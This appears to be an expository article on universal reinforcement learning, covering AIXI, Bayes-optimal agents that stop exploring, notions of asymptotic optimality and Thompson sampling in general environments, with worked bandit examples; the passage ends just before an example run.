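# Thompson sampling and optimism-based exploration for universal reinforcement-learning agents

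## The setting, and what it means for an agent to be optimal in the long run

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward in an unknown environment. In universal reinforcement learning, also called general reinforcement learning, the agent assumes only that its environment belongs to a very large class, typically all environments that a computer program could simulate. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which has a prior that gives simpler environments more weight and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that prior. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy collects more discounted reward on average under the same prior. However, it can stop exploring too early and forever earn less than it could have.

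Thompson sampling and optimism are two ways to keep an agent exploring. A Thompson-sampling agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. An optimistic agent picks, from the environments it has not yet ruled out, the one in which the best policy would earn the most reward, and acts as if that one were true. The main question about these and related agents is whether their performance eventually approaches the best achievable. This can be defined precisely in several ways, and some agents satisfy one definition but not another.

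### Agents and environments

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy maps each history to a probability distribution over actions; a deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action. An environment maps each history and the latest action to a probability distribution over the next percept. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together determine a distribution $\nu^\pi$ over infinite histories. We write $\mu$ for the true environment, and "with probability one" means under $\mu^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows.

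*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount function of finite total weight, these assumptions guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy. Restricting rewards to this range loses little generality, since rescaling bounded rewards does not change which policies are best.

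Most reinforcement-learning theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, so the latest observation serves as a complete state. Many results also assume ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can always get back from any state to any other. Universal reinforcement learning drops both assumptions. Leike objects that the Markov assumption makes the agent more powerful than its environment. A learning agent's behaviour depends on everything it has learned, so a learner is not itself Markov, and an environment that contains another learner generally won't be either. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example without a second learner. The environment gives no observations, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only when it outputs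 "prime" or "composite" and the word correctly describes the number of the current step. No finite set of states can simulate this environment, although a short program can.

Ergodicity is the more important assumption because it makes every mistake repairable. Cohen and colleagues want results relevant to advanced agents in the real world, where some mistakes are permanent (traps), and they warn that an algorithm built for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in non-ergodic ones.

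Dropping these assumptions makes learning harder. In a small Markov decision process, an agent can visit a state many times and average what happened. A full history never repeats, so the agent has to test hypotheses about the whole environment against everything in that history instead.

The setting makes two more assumptions. The first is that the agent's environment class $\mathcal{M}$ is countable and contains the true environment. For the class of all computable environments, this is a weak condition if physics is computable, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011) tie to a strong form of the Church–Turing thesis in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. The second is that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike notes that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a machine whose computation happens inside the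 environment.

### Discounting, value and the effective horizon

An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the agent weights the reward at step $k$ by $\gamma_k \ge 0$, where the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k$ for the weight that remains at step $t$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big],$$

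and the optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from that history. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ normalises the value to lie between 0 and 1. Without this step, as Cohen and colleagues point out, every policy's value would shrink to 0 as the remaining weight ran out, and every policy would "converge to the optimum" for a trivial reason.

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carries all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

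$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, those received after the effective horizon change the normalised value by at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t for a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ equals $\gamma^k$, so the horizon is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ rounded up, whatever the time step $t$. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the effective horizon is always 44 steps, because $0.9^{43} \approx 0.0108$ is above $\varepsilon$ and $0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$ is below it.

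Under other discount functions, the effective horizon can grow with the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter's example is $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, for which $\Gamma_t = 1/t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the horizon is then $99t$, so an agent looks 9,900 steps ahead at step 100 and 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. They give two reasons for allowing growing horizons. The first is that people tend to become less short-sighted as they age, and agents should be free to do the same. The second is mathematical, since the growth of the horizon determines which kinds of long-run optimality an agent can reach. To find out what an unfamiliar plan is worth, an agent may have to follow it for an entire effective horizon. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each such experiment takes up a fixed share of its life.

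### The Bayesian mixture and AIXI

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for every environment in $\mathcal{M}$, with the weights summing to 1. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average of the whole class:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs: $\nu$ gives probabilities for percepts once the actions are fixed, and no probabilities for the actions. After a history, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior

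$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

A useful example from Cohen and colleagues is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The agent receives rewards but no observations. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0; arm 0 gives 1 with probability 1/3. Suppose the agent's class contains this bandit and the same bandit with the arms swapped, each with prior weight 1/2. If the agent pulls arm 1 once and gets a reward of 1, the posterior weight of the true bandit rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

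The Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value under $\xi$. For any fixed policy, the value under the mixture is simply the posterior-weighted average of its values in the separate environments. For the best policy there is only an inequality:

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \le \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^*_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

The right-hand side uses the optimal policy for each environment, while the left-hand side uses one policy for all of them. In the bandit with its mirror image, the right-hand side starts at 2/3. No policy reaches that value under the mixture, because the first pull is worth only 1/2 whichever arm the agent chooses. The difference is the value the agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore explores whenever the information makes up for the reward lost in getting it, as judged under $\xi$ and the discount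 function.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal class and prior. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, built it by joining sequential decision theory to Solomonoff induction, a method that predicts a sequence by averaging over all programs that could have produced it. The class contains all computable environments (and some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below). The prior weight of $\nu$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. One can also write AIXI directly in terms of programs, as Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of these agents, does. For planning up to step $m$ the choice of action is

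$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k\Big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}\ast} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ whose output begins with these percepts when they are fed the actions, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$. The alternating maxima and sums describe planning by choosing the best action, averaging over what might follow, choosing the best reply to that, and so on.

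No program can compute AIXI. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described it as limit-computable, which would mean that some program could print a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although for any fixed $\varepsilon$ there are limit-computable policies within $\varepsilon$ of it. AIXI's definition also depends on the choice of $U$, and that choice greatly affects its behavior.

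### Four kinds of asymptotic optimality

No agent can act optimally from the first step in every environment of a large class, since it has to find out which one it is in. The natural demand is that it learn to act optimally. Let

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

be the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own. The history is random, so the gap is random too, and "the gap goes to zero" can mean several things. Lattimore and Hutter defined a strong and a weak version. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, work with two more. In each case the condition has to hold for every $\mu$ in the class.

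- Strong asymptotic optimality: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability one.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[\Delta_t] \to 0$.
- Asymptotic optimality in probability: for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $\Delta_t > \varepsilon$ goes to 0.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \Delta_k \to 0$ with probability one.

In the two-armed bandit, the optimal policy always pulls arm 1 and has value 2/3. Cohen and colleagues explain that strong optimality there requires the probability of choosing arm 1 to approach 1, while weak optimality requires only that the fraction of pulls that go to arm 1 approach 1. Consider an agent that pulls arm 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and arm 1 at every other step. It makes 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, and its average gap from the optimal value goes to zero, so it is weakly optimal. It is not strongly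 optimal, because the bad pulls never stop and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, its value just before each one is at least $(1 - 0.9) \times 1/3 = 1/30$ below the optimal value.

A randomized agent can explore forever and still be strongly optimal, at least when an experiment takes a single step. For example, an agent that pulls arm 0 with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ makes about 14 bad pulls in the first million steps and, with probability one, never stops making them. It is still strongly optimal in the bandit, because its value is averaged over the random choice of arm before that choice is made, and the probability of a bad pull goes to zero. Combining endless exploration with strong optimality is harder when an experiment lasts for an effective horizon, since an agent halfway through a poor plan is already committed to it, and this lowers its value.

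*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) relaxes the strong criterion, requiring only that the gap eventually stay at or below a fixed $\varepsilon$, up to a margin that shrinks to zero. An agent can meet this relaxed criterion without ever lowering its exploration rate. In the bandit, choosing an arm at random 3% of the time leaves a permanent gap of 0.005.

Strong optimality implies the other three. Optimality in mean and in probability coincide, because the gap lies between 0 and 1. For any $\varepsilon > 0$,

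$$\varepsilon \cdot P(\Delta_t > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \;\le\; \varepsilon + P(\Delta_t > \varepsilon).$$

The left inequality shows that if the mean goes to zero, so does the probability of a large gap. The right one gives the converse. For example, once the chance of a gap above 0.01 is below 0.01, the mean is below 0.02. The converse requires boundedness. A quantity that equals $t$ with probability $1/t$ and 0 otherwise goes to zero in probability, but its mean stays at 1.

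Neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. The agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … is weakly optimal in the bandit but not optimal in mean, since its gap at those steps is at least 1/30 with certainty. For an agent that is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal, divide time into blocks, with block $n$ running from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}-1$. In each block $n$, independently with probability $1/n$, the agent pulls arm 0 throughout. The chance that a given step falls in one of these bad blocks goes to zero as the step number grows, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the series $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ diverges, so infinitely many blocks are bad with probability one. At the end of each bad block, the agent has spent about half of its steps so far on the wrong arm. The time-average of the gap therefore returns to about 1/6 infinitely often and does not converge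 to zero, so the agent is not weakly optimal.

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, and Leike's thesis explicitly leaves open whether it is also weakly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal.

All four definitions compare the agent with $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$, the best value achievable from the current history, whatever the agent did to get there. In an environment where one first action leads to reward 1 at every later step and the other leads to reward 0 at every later step, an agent that picks the wrong one has a gap of zero from then on, because no policy could do better from that history. The agent is therefore optimal by all four definitions. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this when they introduced the definitions and thought it an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments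 where some mistakes can't be undone. Regret does count such a loss, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the first step onwards, but it needs extra assumptions to be useful.

### Counting the bad steps

None of these criteria limits how long an agent takes to do well, so an agent can satisfy the strongest of them and still do badly for its first trillion steps. Sample complexity measures how many steps are suboptimal. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, count the steps at which the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimal value. The sample complexity, for an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, is the smallest number $\Lambda$ such that, in every environment of the class, the count exceeds $\Lambda$ with probability less than $\delta$. They do not normalise the value, so under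 geometric discounting it can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their $\varepsilon$ is ten times as strict as the same number on the 0-to-1 scale.

A strongly optimal agent also makes only finitely many errors larger than any given $\varepsilon$, with probability one. The number of errors may depend on the environment and on chance, whereas sample complexity requires one bound for the entire class. Lattimore and colleagues prove such a bound for finite classes. For infinite classes they identify compactness as the key condition, which means roughly that finitely many environments can approximate the whole class to any given accuracy. Without compactness there is in general no finite bound. The class of all computable environments is not compact, because for every $k$ it contains environments that behave in a familiar way until step $k$ and then change. This is why so many results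 in the theory are only asymptotic, and Leike thinks concrete rates for classes this large are probably impossible.

### What a mixture learns to predict

The proofs of long-run optimality rest on a fact about prediction. To state it one needs a distance between probability distributions. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest disagreement about any event:

$$D(P, Q) = \sup_E |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

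For one pull, the total variation distance between the reward distributions of the bandit's two arms is $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$. For an endless run of pulls, it is 1, the maximum, because the event "more than half of the rewards are 1 in the long run" has probability 1 under one arm and 0 under the other. Closeness in total variation over the infinite future is therefore a very demanding condition. It also bounds differences in value. Since normalised discounted rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the futures it produces in them.

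David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved their merging theorem in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it as an answer to whether two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same stream of data forever will come to agree in their forecasts. Let the data come from $P$, and let $Q$ be the forecaster's distribution. If $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, meaning that every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$, then with $P$-probability one the total variation distance between the forecasts of the entire future under $P$ and $Q$ goes to zero. The theorem is useful here because the data need not be independent, stationary or Markov.

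A Bayesian mixture meets the condition whenever the prior gives the truth positive weight. For any policy $\pi$ and any event $E$,

$$\xi^\pi(E) \ge w(\mu)\, \mu^\pi(E),$$

so an event that the mixture rules out is impossible in the true environment too. A prior weight of $10^{-100}$ is enough, though the theorem gives no hint of how long the merging takes. It follows that $D(\mu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t}) \to 0$ and hence that $V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$, both with probability one. Leike calls the second result on-policy value convergence.

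The same $\pi$ appears on both sides, and the history must also come from $\pi$. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a mixture learns to predict the consequences of the policy the agent follows. Predictions about any other policy are off-policy and can stay wrong forever. Suppose arm 1 of a bandit yields a reward with probability 1/2, and the agent's class contains two environments with equal prior weight, one in which arm 0 yields a reward with probability 1/4 and one in which it does so with probability 3/4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 gets no evidence about which environment it is in, so its posterior never changes and the mixture's estimate for arm 0 stays at 1/2. If the true probability for arm 0 is 3/4, the agent correctly estimates its own value as 1/2, but that value is 1/4 below the best achievable.

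If an agent keeps trying both arms, the theorem applies to both, because the agent's own policy then produces the consequences of each.

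## Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too soon

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only while it expects the information to make up for the lost reward. Failed attempts can lower that expectation until the agent stops exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues work through a small example of this.

### An example with two actions

The environment gives no observations, and the agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives reward 1/2. Action 1 gives reward 0 before some step $i$ and reward 1 from step $i$ on, counting steps from 0. The agent does not know $i$, so its class contains an environment $\nu_i$ for every $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and also $\nu_\infty$, in which action 1 always gives reward 0. The prior weight is 1/2 for $\nu_\infty$ and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ for $\nu_i$ (1/4, 1/12, 1/24, and so on). The discount is geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$, and values lie between 0 and 1.

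An agent that never tries action 1 has value 0.5. An agent could instead try action 1 at step 0, keep taking it if it yields a reward, and otherwise take action 0 forever. With probability 1/4 the true environment is $\nu_0$ and the value is 1. Otherwise the agent gets no reward at step 0 and the value is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The expected value is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, which is more than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent does explore early on.

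Now suppose that the agent takes action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out $\nu_0$ to $\nu_{100}$ and raises the posterior weight of $\nu_\infty$ to 102/103. Even if another try led to a reward of 1 forever in all the remaining environments, its value would be at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

against 0.5 for staying with action 0. Action 0 gives no evidence about $i$, so the posterior stays the same and the comparison has the same result at every later step. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent never finds out. From then on it is 1/2 below the optimal value at every step, and so it fails all four criteria of asymptotic optimality.

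Exploration can end much earlier than step 100. A failed try at step $k$ leaves odds of $k+2$ to 1 in favour of $\nu_\infty$. Another try gains at most 1/2 if $\nu_\infty$ is false and loses $(1-\gamma)/2 = 0.05$ if it is true, so it cannot be worthwhile once $k+2$ exceeds $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. The agent therefore never tries again after a failure at step 9 or later, and if all its tries fail, it makes at most ten. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold moves from step 9 to step 99, so a more patient agent may explore for longer but still stops.

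### Learning only about the policy it follows

This agent never sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. It expects 1/2 from action 0 and gets 1/2, consistent with the merging theorem. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* took the convergence of the mixture to the true environment as an indication that AIXI could behave optimally in any computable environment. A passive forecaster only has to learn to predict its data accurately, but an agent's actions affect which data it gets, and it learns only about the policy it follows.

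A Bayes-optimal agent is more likely to correct an overestimate of an action's value than an underestimate. It tends to take an action it overestimates and so discover the mistake, but it may avoid an action it underestimates, in which case the estimate stays too low.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). Leike's version of the theorem covers every class that contains all computable environments and every prior that gives each of them positive weight. For any Bayes-optimal agent with such a class and prior, the class contains an environment where, with probability one, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value is exactly 1/2 at every step from some point on. The time-average of the gap therefore cannot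 go to zero either, so the agent is neither weakly nor strongly asymptotically optimal.

The proof uses a deterministic environment $\mu$ with a home state. One action gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent at home, and the other starts a long detour without reward. A detour begun at step $t$ lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight is left. However far ahead the agent looks, exploring therefore means losing almost all the discounted reward it could have earned by staying at home.

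Suppose that the agent sets out infinitely often. Each time, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$. The mixture learns to predict the value of the agent's own policy, so $V^*_\xi$ must also approach zero at these moments. But $\mu$ is deterministic and predicts every percept with certainty, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. Staying at home earns 1/2 in $\mu$, and therefore

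$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \ge w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\, V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, w(\mu).$$

This fixed positive bound contradicts the convergence to zero, so the agent starts only finitely many detours. Now take an environment that is identical to $\mu$ through the last detour but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for the exploring action. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it stops exploring in both. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

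*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the problem more narrowly. It says that AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour under some bad choices of universal prior, and that added exploration such as Thompson sampling reduces the problem. Orseau's theorem, as Leike states it, is that the agent fails in some environment whatever its prior, not only when the prior is badly chosen.

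A bad prior can make the agent fail even in very simple environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to build a "dogmatic" prior around any computable policy $\pi$. The construction adds an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. In the new mixture, this environment has weight 1/2 and $\xi$ has weight $\varepsilon/2$. While the agent follows $\pi$, both assign the same probability to everything it experiences, so their relative weights never change. Any deviation has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the agent follows $\pi$ as long as the expected value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$. In a bandit, such a prior can keep AIXI forever on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a task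 that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this last failure because it ignores later punishment. Leike and Hutter suggest extra exploration or optimism as remedies.

### Classes in which the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds

Hutter also proved a positive result, the self-optimizing theorem. Roughly, if some policy can learn to act optimally in every environment of a class, then the Bayes-optimal agent for that class does so too. The precise condition concerns the histories on which that policy has to succeed, and Leike writes that unclear wording on this point has caused great confusion. Consider the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent itself produces in the true environment $\mu$. Suppose there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$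 such that, if the agent switched to $\pi_t$ at step $t$, the gap to the optimal value would go to zero as $t$ grows, whichever environment $\nu$ in the class it then faced. If this holds with probability one for every $\mu$ in the class, the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof rests on one inequality, with all values taken at $h_{<t}$:

$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\,\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big).$$

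The left side is one term of the Bayes-optimal agent's average gap under the posterior. No policy has a smaller average gap, so the right side, which is $\pi_t$'s average gap, is at least as large. The right side goes to zero by assumption, and the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number with probability one. The Bayes-optimal agent's gap in the true environment must therefore go to zero.

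In the two-action example with $\gamma = 0.9$, no sequence of policies meets the condition. A policy that tries action 1 immediately loses 0.05 in $\nu_\infty$, no matter how late it starts. A policy that waits long enough to make this loss negligible loses almost 1/2 in every environment where action 1 already yields a reward. Under the discount function $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, a single step at time $t$ has only $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight. The policy "try action 1 now and keep it if it yields a reward" then has a gap that tends to zero in every environment of the class, so the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

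Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, for agents whose effective horizon grows without bound. In these environments, $\pi_t$ can ignore the history and explore from scratch. Reaching a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, which is a shrinking share of the growing horizon. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class if the horizon is bounded. A growing horizon does not help in the class of all computable environments, because the detour in Orseau's proof lengthens with the horizon.

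### A limit on all deterministic agents

Orseau's theorem leaves open whether an agent that is not Bayes-optimal could do better. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for every computable discount function, no deterministic policy (computable or not) is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

The proof starts with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so the optimal value is 1/2. Call a run of downs a block if it covers more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining at its start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps are enough. At the start of a block the agent's value is at most 3/8, so a strongly optimal agent can play only finitely many blocks, and there is a step $T$ after which it plays none. A second environment is identical until $T$, but completing a block after $T$ makes down give a reward of 1, starting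 with the block's last step. Always playing down there has a value of at least 3/4. The agent never completes a block, so it sees the same history as in the first environment and its value is at most 1/2, which stays at least 1/4 below optimal forever.

The argument fails for randomized agents, because they can let the probability of starting a block of exploration go to zero without ever ceasing to explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to build an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided its horizon stays bounded. Four years earlier, Leike and Hutter had listed strong optimality as impossible, citing the 2011 theorem.

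Lattimore and Hutter also proved two limits on weak optimality. No computable deterministic policy achieves it, because a computable environment can run the agent's program and give reward 0 for the action the program picks and reward 1 for any other. Under the discount function $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy achieves it, computable or not. Half of the discount weight remaining at step $t$ falls between $t$ and about $2t$, and an agent may have to choose down for all of those steps to learn whether doing so unlocks higher rewards. If down gives $\delta$ less reward than up, the agent's value is more than $\delta/4$ below the optimum from step $t$ to step $1.5t$. That is a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so each such experiment raises the average gap back to at least about $\delta/16$.

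### Is stopping a mistake?

The agent in the two-action example is right to stop, given its own expectations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as naturally ceasing to explore once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. The certainty required can be modest. After a failed try at step 9, the agent still assigns a probability of 1/12 to action 1 eventually giving a reward, but it stops because it expects to lose more reward by finding out than it would gain. Cohen and colleagues, who are concerned that exploration can destroy an agent, call stopping "reasonable behavior".

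A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* argues that an agent with a good prior doesn't need to be forced to explore more, because it already explores as much as it should. If the prior is bad, a period of forced exploration may not help enough, because some misleading environments may remain in the posterior and cause disaster later. The commenter allows that forced exploration could help an agent with a "semi-good" prior, one that a known amount of exploration reliably turns into a good prior.

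This defence depends on the prior, since an agent with a dogmatic prior is also right by its own expectations. For pure prediction of a deterministic computable sequence, changing the universal Turing machine behind the prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. They also show that AIXI's Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved, is trivial, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any policy and any rival that does better somewhere, some environment gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action at a point where the two differ, and 0 forever if it takes the rival's. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality, which does not depend on a prior,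 is the only objective and nontrivial standard for agents in general environments.

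## Thompson sampling over a countable class of environments

A Bayes-optimal agent can reject a promising plan forever because the plan looks bad on average over the environments it considers possible. A Thompson-sampling agent draws one environment at a time from its posterior and acts as if that environment were the true one. If an environment has a posterior weight of 1/50, the agent therefore follows the best plan for it about one time in fifty, even if the expected loss from testing that plan outweighs the expected gain.

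### From bandits to general environments

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for bandits, where it means pulling each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. In 2000 Strens applied it to Markov decision processes. A plan in such a process may take many steps to yield reward, so the designer has to decide how long the agent should keep each sampled model. Strens suggested one episode, or roughly the number of steps the agent needs to plan ahead.

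Leike and colleagues credit Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun with first proposing Thompson sampling for general environments, under the name Bayesian control rule. Ortega and Braun start with a set of controllers, each designed for one possible environment, and look for the single controller that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the controller for the true environment. Their solution chooses each action with the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities the controllers assign to it. This amounts to drawing a new environment from the posterior at every step and acting as its controller would.

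Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, proved that with a finite set of controllers the action probabilities converge to those of the right one, under two conditions. The first, boundedness, requires that the evidence against a false hypothesis, measured as a running sum of log-likelihood ratios, stay within a fixed distance of its expected value with high probability. This is demanding, because in an ordinary bandit with noisy rewards the evidence from $n$ pulls fluctuates by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{n}$, which eventually exceeds any fixed distance. The second, consistency, requires that if two hypotheses agree about the part of the dynamics most relevant to one of them, they also recommend the same policy. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) also proves convergence under these two conditions and leaves infinite sets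 of hypotheses to future work.

Leike and colleagues removed both conditions and allowed any countable class. Their agent keeps each sampled environment for an effective horizon before drawing another, and their theorem is about the value of the agent's policy instead of its action probabilities.

### The algorithm

The agent needs a prior, a discount function and a decreasing sequence of positive numbers $\varepsilon_t$ that goes to zero, such as $\varepsilon_t = 1/(t+1)$. It repeats two instructions forever:

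1. At the current step $t$, draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior $w(\cdot \mid h_{<t})$.
2. Follow $\pi^*_\rho$, an optimal policy for $\rho$, for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

During such a block the agent still reacts to what it observes, because $\pi^*_\rho$ is a policy, not a fixed list of actions. But it does not reconsider $\rho$ until the block ends, even if an observation proves $\rho$ false. It then draws a new environment from the posterior given the entire history. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/(t+1)$, a block that starts at step 100 lasts 44 steps, and one that starts at step 1,000,000 lasts 132.

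*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) describes Thompson sampling as averaging over optimal policies. A Bayes-optimal agent first averages the environments into the mixture $\xi$ and then finds the best policy for it. A Thompson-sampling agent finds the best policy for each environment and picks one of these policies at random, with the posterior weights as probabilities.

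The agent keeps a sample this long because it learns nothing from some plans until it completes them. In Leike's example, one action always earns a small reward, and the other starts a path that lasts an effective horizon and earns nothing along the way. There may be a large reward at the end, but the agent can't tell until it gets there. Suppose the path takes 44 steps and the environments with the large reward have a total posterior weight of 1/10. An agent that keeps its sample reaches the end with probability 1/10 per draw. An agent that draws again at every step, and turns back whenever it draws an environment without the reward, reaches the end with probability $10^{-44}$. If the path length is fixed, this agent will still succeed eventually. But if paths that start later are longer, the probabilities of success can shrink so fast that the agent may never complete one.

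Ortega and Braun had noted the same difficulty. A controller that runs a policy too briefly may never reach the region where two hypotheses differ, and it does not know in advance how long it must run the policy. Running it for an effective horizon is long enough as far as reward is concerned, because what happens later hardly affects the value.

### Four rounds with four bandits

Consider a class of four bandits, each with arms a, b, c and d. Every pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the table shows the probability of a 1. The true environment is $\mu$, and each bandit has prior weight 1/4.

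| Environment | a | b | c | d | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | b |
| $\nu_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | a |
| $\nu_2$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 0 | c |
| $\nu_3$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | b |

Let $\gamma = 1/2$ and let $\varepsilon_t = 1/8$ for the first twelve steps. Each block then lasts three steps, because $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. One possible run looks like this, with the posterior after each block on the right:

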